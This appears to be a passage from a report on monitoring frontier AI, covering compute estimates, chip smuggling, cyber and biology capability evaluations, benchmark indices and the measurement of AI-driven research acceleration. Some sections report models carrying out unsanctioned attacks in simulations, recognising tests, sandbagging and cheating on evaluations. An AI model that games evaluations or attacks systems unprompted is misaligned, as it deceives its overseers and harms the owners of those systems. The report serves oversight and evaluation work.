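Even a perfect estimate of a site may not reveal whose models run there. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* cautions that most frontier developers don't own the chips they use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent from companies such as Oracle and Amazon, and the arrangement for any one site is often secret. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so a monitor who counts only what each company owns will learn much less about the developers that rent chips than about the companies that own them. Envision is building Galaxy for two internet companies that it hasn't named, so an outsider can watch the campus grow towards its planned 800 MW but can't add it to any developer's total.

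Renting also makes national totals misleading. American export controls generally allow Chinese customers to use chips in data centres outside China, subject to some restrictions, so Chinese developers may have access to more compute than is located in China. ChinaTalk's newsletter analysis *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tried to account for this. One writer added up chip shipments, domestic production, smuggling and access to Western clouds, and arrived at about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. A colleague estimated how much compute China's AI workloads would need and got 2.8 million. The close match is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the second estimate was published a day after the first and, by its writer's own account, involved much more guesswork.

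Estimating workloads separates chips that serve customers from chips that train models. Satellite images cannot do this, because the same data centre may do both and its cooling runs in either case. Peak speed is also a poor measure of how well a chip serves customers. Pilz and colleagues give the example of Nvidia's H20, which has about a seventh of the H100's raw speed but can match it at running some models, because it moves data in and out of memory quickly. For a monitor concerned with training, it is safest to treat installed compute as an upper limit on what is available for training. A site whose network is too slow for training today could be upgraded, at a cost that Pilz and colleagues put at only 10–20% of the system's total.

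Smuggled chips give off as much heat as legal ones, so the cooling estimate still works. But the analyst then has to guess which chips are using the power. According to the SemiAnalysis figures that Xataka cites, Nvidia's latest chips do about 2.5 times as much computation per watt as China's. An analyst who assumes that a building contains Huawei chips when it contains smuggled Nvidia ones could underestimate its computing power by about that factor.

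Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025 (90% confidence interval 290,000 to 1.6 million). That is about eight times the capacity of Horinger and a third of China's total. The researchers made one estimate from indictments and press reports of chips that left legitimate supply chains, and another from the number of Chinese vendors and the volumes they sold. The two roughly agreed, but the first depends heavily on the assumption that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light. That figure is a reasonable guess, based partly on analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Trade statistics also point to smuggling. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

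Military sites are probably the hardest case. Satellites can photograph them as easily as commercial data centres, but there may be no permits, press releases or investor reports to explain the images. Intelligence agencies may well know more, but they rarely publish it. Spreading training over many small sites would also weaken monitoring of individual sites. Chip sales would still set an upper limit on the total, provided that the manufacturers' figures are complete. But the best public database misses more than half of the world's AI compute, so some very large clusters could exist within that limit without any outsider having found them.

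## Testing for dangerous capabilities

The number of chips a developer has gives a rough idea of how large a model it could train, but not whether that model could take over a company's network or help someone make a biological weapon. The best way to find out is to have the model attempt something similar under controlled conditions. Developers, private testing firms and governments all run such evaluations. A test result is much better evidence of danger than a FLOP count, but it depends on many choices that a single score doesn't show.

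### Capability, tendency and risk

A capability's danger depends on the harm it enables, not on how impressive it is. A model that can reliably break into hospitals' computers is more dangerous than one that can only prove hard theorems. But hacking ability tends to rise with general skill. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) thinks it increasingly emerges as a by-product of progress in programming and autonomy. A developer can therefore end up with a dangerous model without trying to build one.

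A model's capability to do harm is different from its tendency to misbehave, since a very capable model can behave well and a badly behaved one can be too weak to do much harm. Evaluators measure capability by telling a model to attack a test system and seeing whether it succeeds. They measure tendency by giving it some other task and seeing whether it attacks anything without being asked. AISI reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

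Risk also depends on safeguards and access. A developer can train a model to refuse requests for help with hacking, or offer it only to selected customers. These measures don't work well for an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, because users can train the refusals away. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds that the best open-weight model scores about as well as the best closed models did six or seven months earlier. AISI put the gap at four to seven months in its own tests. Tests of closed models therefore also indicate what people may soon be able to do without safeguards.

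### From a threat to a threshold

An evaluation starts from a threat model, a description of who might cause harm, how, and with what resources. For example, the threat might be a small criminal group that wants to take over a company's network but has no expert hackers. The evaluators would then test whether the AI model can do the expert work by itself. If the threat were a state with its own hackers, they would instead measure how much faster those hackers work with the AI model's help.

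The evaluators next choose a set of tasks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes three common approaches, which differ mainly in effort and realism. The least demanding, which takes a few days, is to run standard tests and compare the results with those of an older model that the developer already considers safe. A more demanding approach, which can take a couple of weeks, is to identify a bottleneck, a step that experts believe stops most people from causing the harm, and test whether the model gets them past it. The most realistic approach is to simulate a large part of the attack from start to finish.

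Elicitation means getting the model to perform as well as it can. Evaluators write better prompts, supply tools, allow more computation and often use a version of the model that refuses less. The Forum recommends matching this effort to what the people in the threat model could manage. The score may be the share of attempts that succeed or the number of steps completed. When people take part, it may be the difference in success between those who had the model and those who didn't.

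A threshold then links the score to a decision. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) treats a threshold as the point at which a model may need further assessment, stronger safeguards or both. Under OpenAI's rules, one way for a model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity is to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal. That definition contains no number, so somebody has to judge whether a score satisfies it. The Frontier Model Forum says that deciding what level of performance matters is one of the most challenging parts of testing for bottlenecks.

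### The UK's simulated company networks

AISI's hacking tests are a good example because the institute has published the results and the conditions. Many of the tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a target to retrieve hidden data. No model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of them, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. But each exercise tests a skill in isolation, whereas a real attack may take dozens of steps across many machines.

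AISI therefore built simulated networks, which it calls cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, represents a small, weakly defended company. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, though it averaged 22 across its attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The network had no active defenders, and the models were not penalized for setting off alarms.

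AISI then tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which also solved Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system. The success rates in the table for this version and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 come from *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

AISI spent five months building a much harder network, Zero Energy, with advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. It had stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. On 1 December, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the exact counts.

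| Simulated network | Model | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

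GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). An attacker could easily afford many attempts at these prices.

With only ten runs, a model that succeeds in 3 could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from 7% to 65%, so the rise from 3 to 6 successes is weak evidence that the newer Mythos was better at this network. The Zero Energy results are much clearer, because a model with a true success rate of 70% would succeed 12 times in a row only about 1% of the time.

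The test conditions raise more doubt about the results than the sample size does. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with the models. The network ran automated protection software, but no person or AI responded to its alerts. One standard Windows protection was off because it worked badly in the simulation. The network was also small and used no cloud services, which is unusual for a company today. A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended, although they had no login details.

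Because of this error, Zero Energy tests what the models can do from a foothold inside a network, not whether they can get in. The result still isn't trivial, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The lack of defenders matters more, because a competent security team would have plenty of time to notice a 15-hour run. Peter Haigh, the National Cyber Security Centre's deputy technology chief, wrote that the test doesn't prove AI can reliably compromise any well-protected organisation. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks by themselves. That seems a fair reading of the evidence.

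GPT-6 Astra also did clearly better than GPT-5.6 Sol on a different set of tasks, but the gap was much smaller than the one between failing every run and completing them all. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes these tests, which a private evaluator ran on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy tasks, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none of the elite ones. GPT-5.6 Sol scored between 14% and 17% on each of the first three levels and also solved no elite tasks.

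A modest improvement in a model's reliability can look like a sudden leap when evaluators count only complete successes. If a task has 32 steps and a model has a 90% chance of completing each one, it finishes the task about 3% of the time. At 99% per step, it finishes about 72% of the time. Publishing the average number of steps completed, as AISI did for The Last Ones, gives monitors an earlier warning.

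### Why biology is harder to test

A simulated network runs the same kind of software as a real one, so testing whether a model can take it over is fairly close to testing a real attack. But nobody can safely or legally test whether a model would help someone make and release a dangerous pathogen, so evaluators have to test parts of the process, or harmless stand-ins for it, and infer the rest.

In the cheapest tests, evaluators ask a model questions. For example, they compare its answers about problems in virology experiments with those of specialists. A model that does badly probably can't replace an expert adviser. Doing well shows that a model has knowledge, but the person it advises may still lack the practical skill, equipment or materials to act on good advice.

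An uplift study tests more directly whether a model would help someone cause harm. Researchers give novices a harmless laboratory task, let some of them use the model, restrict the others to ordinary resources, and compare the results. Such studies need many participants to produce a clear result. Suppose 16 of 50 novices succeed with the model and 10 of 50 succeed without it. The measured uplift is 12 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −5 to +29. A developer could accurately report that it found no statistically significant uplift, even though the model might have more than doubled the novices' chances of success.

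The Frontier Model Forum points out that an uplift study can also overstate the danger, because the researchers supply the laboratory, the materials and a clear goal, which an attacker would have to find alone. Bottleneck tests can understate the danger if the experts picked the wrong bottleneck, or if an attacker combines two models that each fail the test but have complementary strengths.

These tests are therefore better at ruling danger out than at establishing it. If novices using a model still perform far below expert level on the key tasks, the developer has a decent argument that the model doesn't remove the main obstacles. If they perform near that level, the argument no longer works, but the developer still doesn't know how much danger the model adds. The Forum says developers may then add safeguards as a precaution or run a fuller simulation. For a monitor, a developer's statement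 that it could not rule out biological danger is much weaker evidence of a dangerous capability than 12 successes in 12 runs of a hacking test.

### Putting developers on one scale

Developers choose different tests for their models, so a monitor often can't compare the models' scores directly. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) addresses this by combining results from many benchmarks, which are standard tests with a common scoring method. This makes sense because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73.

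The index borrows its method from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI uses this formula:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Epoch AI uses published scores to jointly estimate each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope, without using compute or release dates. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty has an expected score of 50%, and the slope determines how quickly the expected score changes on either side of that point. Epoch AI then fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and gives every other model a score with a 90% interval.

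In its newsletter of 11 November 2026, Epoch AI gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 169. Two of the benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty (145.4) but different slopes (0.08 and 0.21). By the formula, Fable 5.2 should score 91% on WeirdML and GPT-6 Astra 87%. Both should score above 99% on ARC-AGI, so that benchmark can barely distinguish them. Combining many benchmarks keeps the scale useful after models have solved the easier ones.

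Small differences between scores should be interpreted cautiously. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, had earlier put GPT-6 Astra at 166. Epoch AI recalculates the whole index as new results arrive, so a score can move without any change in the model. Some of the underlying results also come from developers, who may choose flattering ones, though Epoch AI reduces this problem by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, argues that the method could also detect a sudden acceleration in capabilities, which a monitor would especially want to know about.

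METR, an American research organisation, measures a model's capability by its time horizon, the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, usually 50%. Length here means the time a skilled person needs to do the task. If a model succeeds at half the tasks that take experts four hours, its 50% time horizon is four hours, however long the model itself takes. When Epoch AI launched its index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. That relationship may have changed, but if it still held, the 24 points between GPT-5 and Fable 5.2 would mean a time horizon very roughly 28 times as long.

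Time horizons are uncertain even when researchers measure them directly. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon for hacking doubled every 8 months. Three months later, its estimate was 4.7 months for tasks that models complete with 80% reliability. AISI calls time horizons inexact predictors because models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly, yet easily complete others that people find hard. For the February estimate, AISI also limited models to 2.5 million tokens per task. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used about 29 times that many, so a time horizon measured under that limit could be far too low.

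A general index can also miss a specific danger. In Lee's figures, GPT-6 Astra was only 4 points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, yet it solved Zero Energy in every completed run and Sol never did. The index could hardly have predicted this because, according to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, it contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks. A model built for one purpose may score poorly overall and still be dangerous in its speciality. The index can also overstate a model's ability. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra top it, but Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that neither met the standard Epoch AI sets for its own employees' work.

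Epoch AI now calculates a separate Cyber ECI from 34 additional benchmarks. Its *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that an earlier version, based on about 15 benchmarks, put Mythos Preview 7 months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Most of those benchmarks measured how well a model exploits weaknesses in software. Epoch AI found no benchmark for discovering weaknesses in source code that was still hard enough to separate the best models, and it was much less sure that Mythos Preview was a big advance in that skill. An index of cyber capabilities can therefore leave out the ability to find weaknesses, which attackers also need.

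### Doubts about the scores

The most common doubt about these tests is that evaluators don't try hard enough. A test gives only a lower bound on a model's capability, because better tools, more computation or a skilled human partner might raise the score. Mythos Preview was still improving on AISI's networks when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens. AISI has since shown that raising such limits changes both the measured capability and how fast the best models appear to be improving. A monitor could therefore mistake the effect of a higher limit for a jump in capability, or miss a real jump because the limit was too low.

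A lower bound is still useful when it is high. Evaluators don't need to know GPT-6.2 Astra's maximum capability to conclude that it can take over a network like Zero Energy. Low scores are less conclusive. The Frontier Model Forum suggests leaving a safety margin and treating them as valid only for a limited time, because users often find better techniques soon after a model's release. Evaluators can also keep raising the budget until the score stops improving, which is affordable at $168 a run but not for a study that needs dozens of volunteers and a laboratory.

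Another doubt is that a model may recognise a test and change its behaviour. It might hide bad behaviour or sandbag, which means deliberately performing below its ability. When AISI placed an AI agent in an isolated environment, the agent identified the institute by name and worked out who was operating it, despite some initial countermeasures. This shows how hard it is to build a test that looks like ordinary use, though it doesn't show that the agent changed its behaviour.

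A model's ability to recognize tests is a bigger problem for tests of tendency than for tests of capability, because a model that behaves well when it suspects a test may behave badly elsewhere. A model that takes over a network has shown that it can, whether or not it thought the network was real. Sandbagging can only make a model look less capable than it is, and evaluators have some ways to catch it. AISI has compared ten detection methods, and the Forum treats an unexpectedly low score as a reason to investigate. The ECI could help identify such scores. If a model does far worse at hacking than others with the same ECI score, the evaluator should find out why.

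A model may score too high by cheating, which means finding a shortcut that earns points without the skill the evaluators meant to measure. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so evaluators have to read records of what the model did before they trust a success. The records of long runs are too large to read comfortably, so AISI has released software to help.

Developers' results are hard to compare mainly because they run their tests differently. Epoch AI found that most of the hacking scores it collected were success rates for a single attempt. But on one set of exercises, OpenAI counted a task as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 12 attempts, and on its own simulated networks it allowed 16. Anthropic allowed eight on one benchmark. A model with a 10% chance of success on each independent attempt would score 10% with one attempt, 72% with 12 and 81%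 with 16. Both approaches are valid, but single-attempt scores matter more if failure would alert the victim, and multiple-attempt scores matter more if an attacker can keep trying unnoticed.

Standard methods would remove some of these differences. The Frontier Model Forum recommends using the same prompting techniques for every model compared, checking that the test answers weren't in the training data, and repeating each test with varied wording. Some developers write down their methods and scoring rules before testing, which makes it harder to pick the most convenient result afterwards. AISI has published a protocol for elicitation experiments and gives away its testing software, Inspect, so other evaluators can run a test the same way. An international network of government testing bodies met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue work on common practices, and some of its members also test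 models jointly.

Standardising what evaluators report would be better than fixing a single set-up for every developer, because the right tools and budget depend on the threat model and change quickly. Readers can reasonably compare two tests if they know the model version, the state of its safeguards, the tools, the token limit, the number of attempts and the success rate per attempt for each. AISI's account of Zero Energy comes close to reporting all of this, but other published results often don't. When Epoch AI assembled its Cyber ECI, it had to read several scores off charts, and it couldn't confirm how the security company XBOW had run its tests.

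## Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research

A model that can write software and run experiments can also help its developer build the next model. If it helps enough, capability may rise quickly inside the company before the developer releases anything, and perhaps without an unusually large training run that outsiders could notice. As *The Closing Window* points out, a model that can automate research could drive rapid progress through inference alone, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors without human help.

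How much AI speeds up AI research was the most debated indicator of 2026. Automated research was the main worry of the employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier". On 5 November, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), after spending 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. METR concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls the assessment the most influential new evidence behind a wave of alarm among people who study AI risk.

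### Code, tasks and overall progress

People often confuse the share of code that AI writes, the share of research tasks that AI can complete, and the speed-up in overall progress. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) cites Google's figure that AI generates half of the company's new code. That figure is weak evidence of how much AI speeds up research, because researchers also choose ideas, design experiments, wait for results and interpret them.

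The share of research tasks that AI completes is a more relevant measure, but it depends on how much human help is allowed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. However, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks in the 4–8 hour range.

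Even a large share of tasks can go with a modest speed-up. Suppose a project takes 100 days without AI, and AI makes 80 days' worth of the work ten times faster. That part now takes 8 days and the rest still takes 20, so the project takes 28 days and goes about 3.6 times faster. Computer scientists call the general rule Amdahl's law:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − share + share ÷ factor)

Here the share is the fraction of the original time spent on work that AI speeds up, and the factor is how much faster that work becomes. If AI instantly did the work that took 80% of the original time, the whole project would be only five times faster. The share of code that AI writes can be even more misleading. If coding took 30 days of a 100-day project, and AI now writes 90% of the code ten times faster, the project speeds up by a factor of only 1.3.

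The formula assumes that the list of tasks stays the same. But researchers may save effort by having AI write more code, for example to try many ideas instead of thinking hard about a few, and progress may be faster than the formula predicts. They may also produce a lot of code that they wouldn't have bothered to write before. Kwa, a METR researcher, argues that a large rise in code output at Anthropic could go with a much smaller research speed-up, though some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

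The difference between the share of research that AI automates and how much AI speeds research up matters when setting a threshold. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), suggests that governments should revisit their assumptions if AI substantially automates more than 50% of AI research. Anthropic's threshold, as Rodriguez describes it in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, is the point at which AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. By the formula, AI that did half the work ten times faster would make research 1.8 times as fast overall. A developer could therefore reach RAND's threshold before Anthropic's.

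### Tests, surveys and trials

Anyone with access to a model can test it on research engineering, for example by asking it to replicate a machine-learning paper. If the model is unreleased, only the developer and the evaluators it invites can do so. These tests can give early warning, but most are well-defined software tasks that a program can grade. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026 models would succeed half the time at software tasks that take people years, if the results were easy to check and the work needed few new ideas. It predicted 90% reliability on such tasks when they take people hours or days.

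Real research is harder to grade. When METR (2025) gave an AI agent a small set of real software tasks, its code often passed all automatic tests but very rarely passed human review. Tests also become uninformative once models solve nearly every task in them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

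A developer can instead ask its staff how much AI helps them, but outsiders usually see only what the company publishes. In informal polls, Anthropic employees using the company's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered this very weak evidence because the employees put little effort into their answers and individual gains don't add up to an equal gain for the company. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

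Employees may also judge correctly how much faster AI makes them but misjudge the value of the extra work. METR (2026) distinguished speed from value in its survey of people who use AI tools. For example, if AI lets a researcher make a chart in one hour instead of eight, but the chart wasn't worth making before, the eightfold speedup adds little value. Surveys are more useful for comparisons. Chan and colleagues suggest asking safety researchers and the people who train models the same questions, to see whether AI is helping one group more than the other.

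Controlled trials measure how AI affects developers' speed without relying on their impressions. Researchers randomly choose which tasks developers may use AI for, then compare how long the tasks take. In METR's 2025 trial, developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, even though they thought it was making them faster. This is a good reason to distrust surveys, but the result covers only early-2025 tools and one kind of work.

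In METR's follow-up trial, developers tended to withhold the tasks on which they expected AI to help most, and METR (2026) thought it was probably also missing the most active users of AI. It had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. METR thought its estimate of the speedup was likely a lower bound, and expected the bias to grow as AI improved. Outsiders can run such trials with volunteers, but only an AI developer can arrange one with its own researchers and unreleased models.

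### Compute and unreleased models

As AI takes over more research, a developer may use more of its chips to run AI agents, and those agents may start more of the experiments. Chan and colleagues propose tracking how a company divides its compute among research activities and how much of its research budget it spends on compute. The company can see both directly, while outsiders can only make rough estimates from public sources. But a company may also spend more on compute because it has raised money or chips cost more.

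OpenAI reported that by mid-August 2026, its median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at customer prices, and its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so this is roughly one agent per researcher working around the clock. The ratio doesn't measure how much useful work the agents did. Experiments per researcher also reached a record, but OpenAI notes that it had far more compute than in 2025. Willison (2026) guesses that inference spending jumped in late July because employees got access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra.

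A monitor that tracks only the most advanced model could also mistake a shift in compute for a slowdown. After OpenAI tightened security for Astra in August, the compute allocated to reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59% in a week. Other models took up about 85% of the freed compute, so total use barely changed.

The gap between a developer's best internal model and its best public one is probably the most important indicator that outsiders can't observe. METR saw scores for three unreleased Anthropic models that had finished training between July and October. Anthropic had previously published an estimate that its progress had sped up by a factor of 1.7, and including new unreleased models raised this to 1.9. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that without these models, one could still argue that progress jumped once with Claude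 Mythos and its rate otherwise didn't change.

Monitors could measure the gap between a developer's internal models and the best public models in months. If an internal model reaches a score in July that no public model reaches until November, the gap is four months. If the pace of research had doubled, developers would make as much progress in those four months as they used to make in eight. But a developer that delays a release for safety testing also widens the gap, even if its research is no faster. A monitor therefore needs to know when each model finished training as well as how it scored.

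### How large is the speed-up?

Published estimates range from a slowdown to a twelvefold gain, largely because they measure different things. The table includes figures from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group: an Anthropic survey result it cites, its figures for METR's follow-up trial, and its director Daniel Kokotajlo's own estimate for coding in mid-2026.

| Source of estimate | What it measures | Speed-up |
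|---|---|---|
| METR's 2025 trial | Time per software task | 0.84 |
| METR's follow-up trial | Time per software task | 1.04–1.2 |
| Kokotajlo, mid-2026 | Coding | 2 |
| Anthropic survey, April 2026 | Employees' own estimates | 4 |
| Anthropic polls, October 2026 | Employees' own estimates | 12 |
| METR, October 2026 | Pace of improvement in Anthropic's models | About 2 |

METR's estimate for Anthropic is the only one in the table that measures overall progress. The main published evidence for it is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. If the pace doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have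 been 1.2 times the earlier one, so AI sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7.

There are good reasons to doubt these figures. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other developers are included. METR acknowledged that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the comparison years. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't properly check the 80% figure. One sceptic quoted by Mother Jones complained that the report "is missing too much".

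Progress may also have sped up because the kind of model changed. Epoch AI found that progress accelerated on three of four measures of capability, apparently because of reasoning models, whose scores rose two to three times as fast as those of other models. This is a serious objection to treating any acceleration as evidence of automated research. The objection is less convincing for Anthropic's recent progress, because METR's comparison period, March 2024 to October 2025, already included many months of reasoning models.

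Sceptics also expect bottlenecks. Faster coding doesn't make an experiment finish sooner if the experiment has to wait for chips. In the earlier example, AI made the researchers' work 3.6 times faster. If that work took half of a project's time and waiting for experiments took the other half, the whole project would go only 1.6 times faster. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop further progress at Anthropic within a year, but it wasn't confident in that conclusion and had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment.

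This much uncertainty makes it hard to tell whether a developer has crossed a threshold. In August, Anthropic reported that its models had not yet compressed two years of progress into one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Even the October estimate doesn't settle whether the pace had doubled, because a factor of 2 is well inside the confidence interval.

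Forecasts of AI automation are very sensitive to estimates of this speed-up. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, in large part because it assumed smaller speed-ups before that point. After METR's report, the group moved its forecast earlier, judging in November 2026 that AI able to fully automate AI research would probably arrive in 2027. *Quickly, There's No Time*, a post on thezvi, calls this possible but puts the chance somewhat below 50%, and expresses concern that some people are overreacting to METR's findings. Because changing this one uncertain input can move forecasts by years, it is worth measuring better, and the forecast dates should not be treated as precise.

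### Proposals for common measures

OpenAI's workdays and Anthropic's index scores don't show which company is accelerating faster. In September, OpenAI called for "shared standards of measurement" and said the law should require developers to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. Three days later, OpenAI's head of global affairs asked governments to develop common ways to measure that progress (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). Neither document specifies which measures every company should use.

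Sarma and colleagues make a somewhat more specific proposal to combine METR's time horizon, scores on privately held benchmarks and researchers' assessments of how much AI helps them, and to update these measures far more often than once a year. They think developers are best placed to monitor the automation of their own research, but may hesitate to share the results if rivals don't. They therefore suggest voluntary commitments across the industry or information-sharing agreements arranged by governments.

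The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, wants AI companies to publish more. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues ask them to disclose how AI capabilities improve in general, which research tasks AI can automate, how far each company has automated its research, how it manages the risks, and what behaviour it trains its models to follow. They would make disclosure compulsory only for risk management, incidents and intended model behaviour. They argue that the leading American and Chinese companies already understand most of the general technical information, so publishing it wouldn't change who is ahead. Chan and colleagues are more cautious, and suggest that companies give governments confidential figures, such as how they divide their compute, from which governments could publish industry totals.

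Anthropic is even more cautious about disclosing the causes of its acceleration. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that revealing exactly what drives it could give others a roadmap for going faster. That objection is much weaker for a dated score of each developer's best internal model on a common index, which would show how fast capability was rising without explaining how the developer had achieved it. Anthropic did let METR publish its estimate of that pace.

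## How indicators go out of date

An accurate indicator can still mislead a monitor who relies on it for too long. Better methods let developers build equally dangerous models with less compute, so some begin to fall below a FLOP threshold they would once have exceeded. The best models eventually get full marks on a test, which then can't measure further improvement. The quantities in a report also keep changing after its writers have collected the figures. These problems need different remedies, and a remedy for one can make another worse.

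### The falling cost of a given capability

Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Despite the name, it usually includes gains from better training data as well as from better algorithms. If the compute needed falls by the same factor each year, then:

compute needed later = compute needed now ÷ factor^years

Suppose a government sets a reporting threshold at 10^26 FLOP because models trained with that much compute have just become able to take over a small company's network. If the compute needed for this ability falls by a factor of 3 each year, it will be about 3.3×10^25 FLOP after one year and 1.1×10^25 after two. A developer could then train nine such models with the compute that one used to need, and none of them would trigger a report. After 25 months, the compute needed would fall below even the EU's threshold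 of 10^25 FLOP.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) applies the same rate to chips. A model that took 10,000 H100 chips to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 in 2024, so monitors have to watch a wider range of compute over time. The cost of computation also falls by a factor of about 1.3 each year. Together, the two trends would cut the cost of a $100 million training run to less than $7 million in two years.

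The threefold rate comes from a 2024 study of pre-training by Anson Ho of Epoch AI and colleagues, and its updated 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 64. In a February 2026 post for Epoch AI's newsletter, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho reviews later estimates and gives a personal best guess of 10, with an 80% chance that the true factor is between 2 and 50. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used two families of Meta's LLaMA models to estimate how much compute alone improves a model and attributed the remaining gains to algorithmic progress, which gave factors of 4 and 5.

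The highest estimate is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with AI risk. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* finds the models that reached each of several capability levels with the least compute so far, and measures how quickly that minimum fell. This is close to what a monitor wants to know, but the trend for each level depends on only a few models, so it can be misleading. Ho gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly, and used about a fifth of the training compute. If that rate continued for a year, it would be a 240-million-fold improvement.

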